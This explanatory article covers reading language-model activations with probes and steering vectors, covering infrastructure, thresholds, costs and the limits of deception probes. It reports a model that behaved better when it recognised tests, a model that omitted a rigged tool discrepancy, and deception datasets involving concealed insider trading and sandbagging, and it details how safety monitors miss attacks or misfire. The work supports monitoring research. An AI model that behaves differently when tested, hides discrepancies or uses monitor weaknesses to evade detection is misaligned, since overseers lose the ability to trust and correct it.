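# Using a language model's internal representations as inputs to other software

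## Background: reading a model's state instead of its text

A language model is a neural network that generates text one piece at a time. Software built on one usually sends it a prompt, waits for the reply and extracts a score, label or command from the text. This value is a parsed output. While producing the reply, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A program with access to the activations can get its value from them instead of from the text. A readout is any procedure that turns activations into a value a program can use.

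A program that checks arguments might give a language model some premises and a candidate conclusion, then ask for a yes or no on whether the conclusion follows. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) ran this check 1,200 times on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit, most often a flipped negation. The model answered YES every time, so its answers were right exactly half the time and gave no information about which conclusions were valid. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the activations of one layer in the middle of the network, and it was right in 89.8% of cases when tested on arguments whose logical structure was not in its training data.

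The larger Qwen3-8B failed differently. It could mostly tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, but 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, which lowered the accuracy of its parsed output to 84.8%, below that of the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family. A classifier given the 8B model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, scored a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one about 99% of the time. These results come from synthetic arguments in English and models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap between classifier and parsed output would be in commercial systems.

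### What there is to read

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its output back into it. At any layer, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it to the input and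 starts again.

"Activations" covers all the vectors that the model computes at each layer for each token, but most readouts use the residual stream, because whatever an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The model's later layers read from the same stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, traces features in two language models that some layers write into small parts of the residual stream and later layers read.

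Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a weighted sum can recover useful information from a deep, nonlinear network because the network's layers exchange information largely through linear maps. A feature that one part of the model passes to another through these maps must lie along a consistent direction, whatever the context. Their argument covers only features passed this way. When they gave a small transformer a nonlinear output stage, some training runs reached about 95% accuracy on an arithmetic task, while a linear classifier on the same vectors reached about 20%.

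The simplest readout is a probe, a small classifier or regressor trained on a model's activations. A developer runs labelled inputs through the model, saves the activations at one layer and fits the probe's weights to predict the labels from those activations. The model's own weights do not change. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe adds only its own small calculation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

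A steering vector is a direction in a model's activation space. Projecting an activation onto this direction measures a property, and adding the direction to the activation changes what the model does. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an example from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become good at recognising tests, so its rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0%. When researchers subtracted a vector for that recognition, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%.

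Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as thousands of entries, called sparse features, of which only a few are active. People look at the inputs that activate a feature and name it if they can, and a program can then use its value directly. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs and came to think they were a powerful tool for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but that a purpose-built dataset works better for a target known in advance.

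### Schemas and token probabilities

Between free text and activations lie two options that many developers already use, and a readout has to compete with both.

Free text is awkward to parse even when the answer in it is right. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) had a model answer 1,319 school mathematics problems once, then applied three plausible extraction rules to the same replies. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "final answer is" or a closing equals sign gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up an intermediate step.

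A schema removes most of this trouble. It describes the fields and types the reply must have, usually for JSON, a common data format. The developer supplies the schema, and the model can produce only text that fits it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the method, constrained decoding. The server converts the schema into a grammar, determines after every token which tokens the grammar allows next, and sets the probability of all others to zero. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that, in its tests, this method raised five small models' rates of valid output from between 78.6% and 92.9% to 100%.

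Valid output can still contain the wrong value. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this "wrong answer, valid schema", and Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how common it is across 21 models available that spring. Each model received a source text, a question and a schema. On the benchmark's weighted average, the top-ranked model, GPT-5.4, returned valid JSON for 99.3% of records and got every field right for 46.9%. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of individual fields right on written passages and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" in place of "American" as an error, along with correct items in the wrong order, so some of these errors are only differences in wording or order. Other errors add a detail that the source does not support. In one example, the reply lists a musician as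 an "American country music artist" where the text supports only "country music artist", an error that no format check would catch.

The constraint can also reduce accuracy. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the schema modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that they sometimes made extraction worse. The suggested reason is that a constrained model has to fill in the whole structure, while a model working from an ordinary prompt can skip a field it has trouble with.

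Token probabilities are one step closer to the activations. Before each token the model gives every entry in its vocabulary a raw score, which *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) defines as a logit, an unnormalised log-probability. A program can compare the logits for "yes" and "no" and never look at the reply. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, gives the usual formula. With $s_t$ for the logit of token $t$, and $T_{yes}$ and $T_{no}$ for the tokens that count as each answer,

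$$p_{yes} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T_{yes}} e^{s_t}}{\sum_{t \in T_{yes} \cup T_{no}} e^{s_t}}$$

It also computes the total probability of yes and no among all tokens. If this total is low, the model was about to write something else, and the ratio of yes to no means little.

In the opening case, token probabilities recover much of the information that the text loses. Villuri and colleagues computed the margin, which is the YES logit minus the NO logit, and found that it was higher for the valid conclusion than for the invalid one in about 89% of pairs. The model still wrote YES every time because all 1,200 margins were positive. Moving the cut-off from zero to a value fitted on other arguments raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, without access to activations. The margin is a fixed weighted sum of the entries in the model's last vector, so every language model already has one built-in readout, and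 a probe is worth using only where it does better than that readout.

A model's built-in first-token probabilities can also mislead, since the first token need not match the answer that follows. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that these probabilities badly misrepresent the written answers of models tuned to follow instructions, especially where the model may refuse. Verma scored one model on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions by parsing its written answers and by reading its first-token probabilities. The parsed answers scored 77.20%, while the first-token probabilities scored 21.10%, about what guessing would give, under a prompt format that did not reliably put the answer letter first. The gap was 12.6 points on a second model and 1.6 on a third, so there is no standard correction.

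### What a program needs from an input

A program that acts on a value, whatever its source, needs that value to have a defined meaning and a known error rate, and to be stable across inputs and versions. The program also needs a way to detect failures.

A probe's score between 0 and 1 is harder to interpret than a true-or-false field named "same nationality", because its meaning depends on the labels used to train the probe. The probes in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) were trained on labels from a language model acting as judge, and the finished monitor applies one fixed policy to one particular model. A high score means, at best, that this judge would probably have flagged the passage under that policy. It does not mean that the user is an attacker. Test accuracy alone also cannot show whether a probe detects even the labelled property.

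The error rate has to cover the whole path from the model to the program. Verma's extraction rules had very different error rates on the same text, so a model's published accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the value the program receives.

That rate must also hold when conditions change. In the argument-checking case, the fitted cut-off carried over to new logical structures, but only partly to new phrasings of the prompt. Accuracy on the new phrasings was 77–83% where the margins lay in a similar range and 63–75% where they had moved. Changing the model causes more problems for a probe than for a prompt. A developer can send an old prompt and schema to a new model and check the output, but a probe's weights are fitted to the activations of the model that supplied its training data.

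Some failures are easier to detect in text than in a probe's output. When Qwen3-8B wrote neither YES nor NO, a program could notice and try again, and OpenAI marks refusals and cut-off replies so that software can catch them. A probe returns a number for any vector of the right length, even if the input was unlike anything in the probe's training data, and the number alone doesn't reveal the problem. Wrong values in valid JSON are just as hard to detect.

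### Thresholds and error rates

Most readouts give a score, and the developer turns it into a decision by choosing a threshold, the score at or above which the program acts. Suppose a readout looks for harmful requests, and nine test messages receive these scores:

| Message type | Scores |
|---|---|
| Harmful (the target) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Harmless | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the program flags one of the five harmless messages (a false-positive rate of 20%) and misses one of the four harmful ones (a miss rate of 25%). Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the false-positive rate to zero but increases the miss rate to 50%. At 0.3, the program flags every harmful message, but also 60% of the harmless ones.

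AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The table contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful message scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Researchers like AUROC when one class is rare, because a useless classifier can then have high accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports AUROC instead of accuracy. Only 17% of the states probed in one model belonged to the positive class, so a classifier that always predicted the negative class would have been 83% accurate.

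A high AUROC does not guarantee accurate decisions. The margin in the opening case had an AUROC of 0.887, but the decisions based on it were right only half the time because the threshold was in the wrong place. Most alarms can also be false when harmful messages are rare. If the readout in the table, with its threshold at 0.6, is applied to 10,000 messages of which 20 are harmful, it catches 15 of the 20 but also flags 1,996 harmless messages, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged messages is harmful. This is why Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted mix of both error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic.

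### From research tool to working component

Probes began as a way of studying networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of several image-recognition networks. In one of these, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. But on handwritten digits, even the layers of an untrained network cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%, so a successful probe does not prove that training put the information there.

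Others applied the method to language models. *LPASS* (2025) describes the typical setup, in which a probe after each layer predicts a simple property, such as the number of lines in a piece of code. Around 2023 the purpose began to shift. Villuri and colleagues recount that in that year Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to detect false statements, and Li and colleagues located model components related to truthfulness and intervened on them. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) compared probes with strong text classifiers as monitors for harmful output. It found that the probes were competitive in accuracy and made different errors from the classifiers.

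By January 2026, publicly available versions of Gemini used probes that Google DeepMind had built to detect cyber-attack requests. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to detect the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also report that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned the probes.

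## From activations to a value a program can use

For a 1,000-token prompt, the residual stream of Qwen3-8B holds about 147 million numbers (1,000 tokens × 36 layers × 4,096 entries). A readout reduces them to one value. The developer chooses a layer, captures its activations, chooses which tokens to read, scores each token, combines the scores, compares the result with a threshold and passes a value to the program. A mistake at any step can go unnoticed unless the developer tests for it, because the probe still returns a number.

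### Choosing a layer

A probe's weights fit only the layer they were trained on. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through the model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Earlier research, summarised in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026), found more information about grammar in the lower layers and more about meaning in the higher ones. A probe for a property like harmful intent would therefore probably do badly very near the input.

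The choice of layer sometimes matters little. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) trained probes to detect toxic comments at five layers of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The probe at the lowest layer had an AUROC of 0.82, and the other four were between 0.84 and 0.85, too close together to distinguish with a test set of 300 comments.

Meyoyan and Del Corro avoided choosing a single layer by training a probe that learns a weight for every layer. On toxic prompts, the probe spread its weight over roughly the last twelve layers of a 28-layer model, while on harmless ones it relied mostly on the last two. They take this as a sign that a single layer can miss evidence. But all three probe designs they compared read every layer, so the comparison doesn't show how much a single-layer probe would lose. Trying several layers on validation data takes little compute, and a developer who does this should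 save the layer number with the probe.

### Capturing the activations

To capture activations, a developer attaches a hook, a piece of code that copies a layer's output whenever the layer runs. The hook can easily copy the wrong vector. In vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for serving a model to many users, each layer of a Llama-type model returns two vectors, and the residual stream is their sum. A simple hook copies only the first, which is the layer's latest addition to the stream. Khatri reports that the resulting error is about as large as the values themselves. Khatri's library, which runs probes inside serving software, adds the two vectors, and its release test checks that the result matches a second implementation to within one part in a thousand.

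A serving engine also stacks tokens from several users' requests into one table at each step, and the layout changes at the next step. If request A contributes three prompt tokens and request B contributes one newly generated token, rows 1–3 belong to A and row 4 to B. One step later, each may have a single row. At every step, the capture code has to work out from the engine's scheduling records which rows belong to which request. If it is off by one row, one user's request gets the score for another user's request.

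A third source of error is training on activations from one program and deploying on those from another. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between vLLM's activations and those of Transformers, the library many researchers use, can cause bugs.

### Choosing token positions

In most language models, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Among the prompt's tokens, only the last has a vector that can depend on the whole prompt, and that vector is available before the model writes anything. A readout that uses only this token needs one vector per prompt.

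Reading the vector at the last token can be unreliable, though. If a developer adds a closing instruction to the prompt template, a different token comes last, and the probe reads a vector unlike those it was trained on. The last token's vector may also lack a detail from early in a long prompt.

The alternative is to read many tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) marks a set of tokens in each sample and compares three ways of using them: taking the last one, averaging all their scores, and learning a weight for each. A readout can also read each token of the reply as the model generates it. The developer then can't specify the reply's last token, because the reply's length is still unknown.

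### Scoring the tokens and combining the scores

Kramár and colleagues set out the main designs in a common notation, lightly adapted here. A prompt has $n$ tokens, and $x_j$ is the activation of token $j$ at the chosen layer, a vector of $d$ numbers. A linear probe has a vector $w$ of $d$ learned weights. It multiplies each entry of $x_j$ by the matching weight and adds the products, which gives the token score $w^\top x_j$. The simplest way to score the whole prompt is to take the mean:

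$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

The moving-average probe takes its weights $w$ from a trained mean probe but combines the scores differently. It keeps a running value $E_j$, which starts at $E_0 = 0$, and returns the highest value it reaches:

$$E_j = \alpha\, w^\top x_j + (1-\alpha)E_{j-1}, \qquad f_{\text{EMA}} = \max_{j} E_j$$

The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly earlier tokens lose influence on the probe. Kramár and colleagues used 0.5, so each token counts half as much as the one after it.

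The other designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, shared by all tokens, which turns $x_j$ into a shorter vector $y_j$. An attention probe then has $H$ heads. Each head $h$ has two learned vectors: $q_h$ determines how much weight a token gets, and $v_h$ determines the token's score. The probe computes a weighted mean for each head and adds the results:

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_h^\top y_j}\,(v_h^\top y_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_h^\top y_j}}$$

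MultiMax drops the weights and takes the highest-scoring token for each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{1 \le j \le n} v_h^\top y_j$$

The maximum of rolling means looks for a high-scoring passage instead of a single token. In the plain version, from McKenzie and colleagues, the probe averages the token scores in every run of $m$ adjacent tokens and returns the highest average. Kramár and colleagues added attention weights within each window. For one head, with vectors $q$ and $v$ and a window that ends at token $t$,

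$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} a_j\,(v^\top y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} a_j}, \qquad a_j = e^{q^\top y_j}, \qquad f_{\text{roll}} = \max_{t}\, \bar{v}_t$$

Their default was ten heads and windows of ten tokens.

To train any of these probes, a developer adds a learned constant $b$ to the prompt's score $f$ and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1 with the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. An optimiser then adjusts the weights so that these numbers match the labels. Kramár and colleagues trained on 3,175 prompts, none of them long, with one label for each whole prompt, so nobody had to mark which words were harmful.

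### An illustrative example

The combining rule can greatly change the score, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens. Ten adjacent tokens contain a harmful request and score +4 each, and the other 990 score −1 each. The mean is (10 × 4 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.95, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The highest mean over any ten adjacent tokens is +4. The table gives the results for the other rules, and for the same ten tokens in a million-token prompt.

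| Combining rule | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.95 | −1.00 |
| Highest moving average (α = 0.5) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 2.0 | −0.99 |
| Highest single token (MultiMax with one head) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Highest ten-token window | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The attention row assumes that a token with score $s$ gets weight $e^s$, as in the "softmax probe" that *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes. Each harmful token then counts about 148 times as much as a harmless one, which is enough among 1,000 tokens but not among a million. A trained attention probe can learn sharper weights, but a long enough prompt will dilute those too.

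Rules that take a maximum avoid dilution but are more prone to false positives. If one harmless token scores +4 among tokens at −1, MultiMax with one head returns 4, the moving average peaks at 1.5, and the best plain ten-token window scores −0.5. Averaging over a passage reduces the effect of a single misleading score.

Scoring by windows also fails when a prompt has enough of them. Suppose one harmless window in 100,000 scores above the threshold by chance. A 1,000-token prompt has 991 windows, so it triggers a false alarm about 1% of the time. A million-token prompt has almost a million windows, and about ten will score above the threshold. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.995%. Neighbouring windows share tokens, so high scores come in clusters and the true chance is lower, but even if every cluster contained ten windows, it would be 63%.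 Keeping false alarms at 1% for prompts of that length would require that only about one window in 100 million score above the threshold by chance, assuming independent windows.

Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems on very long prompts, where their mean probe missed nearly every attack and one version of MultiMax flagged most harmless prompts. They chose the attention-weighted windows for further tests. On 12 public datasets where the test inputs resembled the training data, the ordinary attention probe was among the best, so more complex probes are useful mainly when a short harmful passage may sit inside a long prompt. Switching from the simplest design to the best one improved results about 13 times as much as picking the best of 100 random starting points typically did.

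### Setting the threshold and returning a value

The program acts when $\sigma(f + b)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Kramár and colleagues chose $\tau$ to minimise the weighted average error $\sum_i c_i e_i / \sum_i c_i$, where $e_i$ is the error rate on validation dataset $i$ and $c_i$ is its weight. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks 2. They had first given missed attacks a weight of 1, which produced fewer false alarms, but they raised it because too many attacks got through.

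These weights reflect how much the operator minds each kind of mistake, which training data cannot determine. As the example shows, the right threshold also depends on the combining rule and on prompt length. A developer who replaces the mean with a maximum, or starts accepting longer prompts, has to set the threshold again.

The value returned can be a label or a ranking as well as a yes or no. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in for reading and changing a model's internal state while vLLM serves it. One of its example probes labels answers to scientific claims as entailment, contradiction or unverifiable. Another example uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token, to rank the database columns needed to answer a question before the model writes any query.

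The developer also decides whether generation should wait for the readout. Khatri's library supports both options. A probe that runs in line with generation can stop the reply. In a demonstration on GPT-2 with a threshold of 0.5, a friendly comment about a recipe scored 0.025 and generation continued, while an insult scored 0.991 and generation stopped after one of the 20 allowed tokens. A probe that runs alongside generation doesn't delay the text but may produce its score too late to stop it.

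Slow probes make it harder to decide whether generation should wait for each score. Khatri tested a probe that took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model. When generation waited for the probe, throughput fell by 53%. When it didn't wait, text came at normal speed, but the probe missed about half the activations. In vLLM, waiting on one request delays every other request in the same batch. Probes can also crash or time out, so the developer needs to decide whether the program continues unchecked or stops when it has no score.

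### What a readout costs

If a program is already running Qwen3-8B, adding a linear probe takes 4,096 more multiplications per token on top of the model's roughly 8 billion, an increase of about one part in two million.

Attention probes look more expensive, because each new token changes the relative weights of all the earlier ones. But Kramár and colleagues show that a program can update the result without going back. For one head, let $s_n = q^\top y_n$ and let $r_n = v^\top y_n$ be the score of the newest token. The program keeps only the sum of the weights so far, $Z_n$, and the weighted mean so far, $A_n$:

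$$Z_n = Z_{n-1} + e^{s_n}, \qquad A_n = A_{n-1} + \frac{e^{s_n}}{Z_n}\,(r_n - A_{n-1})$$

It can then discard the token's activation. Total work grows in proportion to the length of the text, while memory use stays constant.

Measured overhead is higher than this estimate, largely because moving activations takes time. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in published in the UK AI Security Institute's code repository, copies activations from the graphics processor to main memory, compresses them and returns them with the reply. Extracting one layer's activations for every token made a 30-billion-parameter model about 20% slower than plain vLLM. A probe that ran on the graphics processor and returned only a score would avoid most of that copying. Khatri's library doesn't yet do this. Its published timings come from GPT-2 on a laptop, where eight small neural-network probes added 2.7% to the time per token,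 so they are a poor guide to the overhead for a large model on fast hardware.

Meyoyan and Del Corro compared probes with the usual alternative, a separate model that checks each prompt first. The underlying model had 3 billion parameters and generated one token per prompt:

| Set-up | Time per prompt | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With the simplest probe | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
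| With the most accurate probe | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| With a separate 8-billion-parameter checker | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

The most accurate probe has up to 35 million parameters of its own and increased the running time by about half, or 14 milliseconds. That share would be much smaller with a longer reply, because the probe runs only once, on the prompt. These savings apply only if the program has another reason to run the model. Otherwise, the model has to process the prompt just for the readout.

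Training takes more computing resources than use, and much of what it needs is storage. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of Qwen3-8B's activations for a sequence of about 8,000 tokens take up 268 megabytes, at two bytes per number. A single layer of the same width would need about 8 gigabytes for a million-token prompt. Keeping only the last token's vector from one layer takes 8 kilobytes per prompt. Khatri collected activations from 2,000 comments and trained a probe on them in about four minutes on a laptop.

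Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when a probe reads one layer, so that developers can try many designs without rerunning the model. They note that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, whose probes read many layers, recommend generating activations during training instead, because storage grows with the number of layers. Long prompts make training more expensive with either method. When Kramár and colleagues included them, the activations no longer fit in their processors' memory and the cost rose 22-fold, so they looked for designs that could learn from short prompts alone. Stored activations can also reveal what users wrote, so Meyoyan and Del Corro advise restricting access to them and deleting them soon.

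### Who can build one

Building a readout requires access to the model's internals while it runs. Companies that serve their own models have this access, as Google does with Gemini, and so does anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model. Customers who send prompts to a commercial model and get text back generally do not. NDIF's *Get Started* says that ordinary commercial services "do not let us access model internals".

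Such a customer could run the same text through an open model and apply a probe to that model's activations. This may work well for classifying the text, but it requires running a whole second model, and it doesn't measure the activations of the model that writes the reply.

Support for extracting activations has improved quickly for people who run their own models. The serving engine vLLM has had built-in extraction since version 0.18.0. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the operator lists the layers to save, and the engine writes a file of activations for each request. By default it saves activations only for the prompt tokens, but the operator can include the generated ones. The operator must switch off chunked prefill, which processes long prompts in pieces. SGLang also has a setting that returns activations, off by default. Both engines provide raw activations, so the developer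 still has to supply the probe, the combining rule and the threshold.

Add-ons handle more of the work. The IBM plug-in runs with vLLM's standard server and, since version 1 in November 2026, has kept the engine's main speed optimisation switched on. Khatri's library must switch it off, and its vLLM support is experimental and validated only with a single model worker. *vLLM-Lens* can spread a model across several machines. Its developers used four machines to run three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes a modified inference server that collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a similarly large model.

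Researchers without such hardware can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service that hosts open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-405B. A researcher writes code that reads or changes activations, and the service runs it on a model that many users share (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). *eDIF* (2025) describes a compatible cluster for Europe. Both exist for research, so a company could use them to test whether a probe works on a large open model, but would need its own servers to put that probe into a product.

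## What a successful readout proves

A deception probe's high score on test data shows that something in the model's activations varies with the labels. By itself, the score doesn't show that the model represents its own deception, or that the probe has found what causes it. Finding out what the probe detects, and whether the model uses it, takes further tests.

### Three claims and how to test them

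The weakest claim is that a program can decode a property from the activations. A probe supports this claim if it scores well on examples that were not in its training data. A good score is little evidence of what the model does with the information. In the argument-checking case, the probe did well even though the model always wrote YES.

A stronger claim is that changing the activations changes the output. The standard test is activation patching, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, set out as a formula. A researcher runs a model $M$ on an input $x$, such as "Paris is the capital of", and on an alternative $x'$, "Rome is the capital of". The researcher then repeats the first run, but replaces the activation $h$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ with the one from the second run:

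$$\text{effect} = d\Big(M(x),\; M\big(x;\, h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x')\big)\Big)$$

Here $d$ is any measure of the difference between two outputs, such as the change in the probability of "France". Patching swaps the whole vector, including any information unrelated to the property. Two other tests act on a single direction $v$ of length 1. Ablation removes that direction, replacing $h$ with $h - (v^\top h)\,v$. Steering adds it, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ for some strength $\alpha$. Both tests need a comparison with a random direction, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb the output.

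The strongest claim is that the model used the information in producing a particular output. Interventions can mislead about this in both directions. Suppose a toy model outputs the larger of two numbers in its activation, $a$ and $b$. If both are 1, the output is 1, and setting $a$ to 0 leaves it at 1. This ablation makes $a$ look irrelevant, though $a$ alone would have been enough to produce the output. If instead $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, setting $b$ to 3 changes the output to 3, though $b$ contributed nothing to the original output.

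Real models can hold many more than two copies. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly searched for directions that encode deception, removing those already found. They found about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. If a researcher ablates one of these directions and the model behaves as before, it may still be using the others.

A case from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to showing which information a model uses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The researchers built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each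 sparse feature contributed to the reply. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result, so the wrong number could be decoded. But a feature for "ends in 91" had more influence on the reply, and it came from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question. The graph only estimates influence, and building it took far more work than training a probe.

### Controls for a probe

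A linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries can perfectly separate almost any set of 4,000 examples, whatever their labels, so high accuracy on its training data isn't evidence that the activations encode those labels. One way to check a probe's score on held-out examples is to repeatedly shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and score it again on held-out examples. The shuffled scores should centre on chance, and their spread shows how high a score luck alone can produce with a test set of that size.

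Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a stricter check for probes that label individual words, for instance as nouns or verbs. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The measure is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{task accuracy} - \text{control-task accuracy}$$

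Suppose a neural-network probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, while a linear probe scores 96% and 71%. The neural network's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 5 points, and the linear probe's is 25. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its accuracy is better evidence about what the activations encode, because the neural network could have reached almost the same score by memorising. A deception probe may likewise memorise scenarios if its dataset reuses a few dozen of them. Testing on scenarios absent from the training data guards against this.

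A probe can also predict the label from surface features. If lies in the training data are longer than honest replies, it can succeed by measuring length. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 163,016 conversations with equal numbers of true and false statements, and controlled for length and number of messages. Models wrote some of the lies freely, so the team added pre-written examples to the same groups, because the probe could otherwise have learned to distinguish freely written text from pre-written text.

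An input-only baseline, a classifier given only the text, reveals shortcuts that nobody thought to remove. If it does as well as the probe, the activations have added nothing measurable, although the probe may still take less compute to run. Activations also depend on the model's weights, so a probe could detect properties that may not be detectable from the text, such as whether this particular model has a hidden goal.

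### How a "deception" probe can detect style

Suppose a developer collects 100 replies. Most of the lies come from a role-play in which the model sells a faulty car, and most of the honest replies answer geography questions:

| | Lies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sales talk | 45 | 5 |
| Geography | 5 | 45 |

A probe that detects only sales talk is right on 90 of the 100 replies. It would easily beat probes trained on shuffled labels, and if the replies are all of similar length, controlling for length would change nothing. But on a new set with 25 replies in each cell, it would be right half the time. The developer could have found the problem by comparing lies with honest replies on the same subject, or by noticing that counting the words "bargain" and "mileage" worked about as well as the probe.

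### Deception probes under test

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using the same statements in its honest and deceptive examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each training example instructed the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then presented a factual statement as the model's own reply. The label recorded which instruction the model had received. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe might train on "The blue whale is the..." without the word that would make it true or false. The probe therefore learned how the instruction changed the activations, from sentences in which the model had not yet said anything false.

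This probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests of more realistic deception, which included concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. But it sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and Parrack and colleagues (2025) later found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same recipe on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, and got an average AUROC of 0.689. On one dataset, where the model is under pressure to deny facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, so honest replies usually scored as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained on each dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained information that separated lies from honest replies, but it often wasn't what the probe had learned from sentences about whales. The wording of the two instructions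 accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, and the choice of layer accounted for 2.7%.

A monitor that reads every reply needs a low false-positive rate, and the results look weaker at a rate of 1%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of deceptive replies in a role-play dataset at that rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a reply by its average score. With the threshold set correctly, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies.

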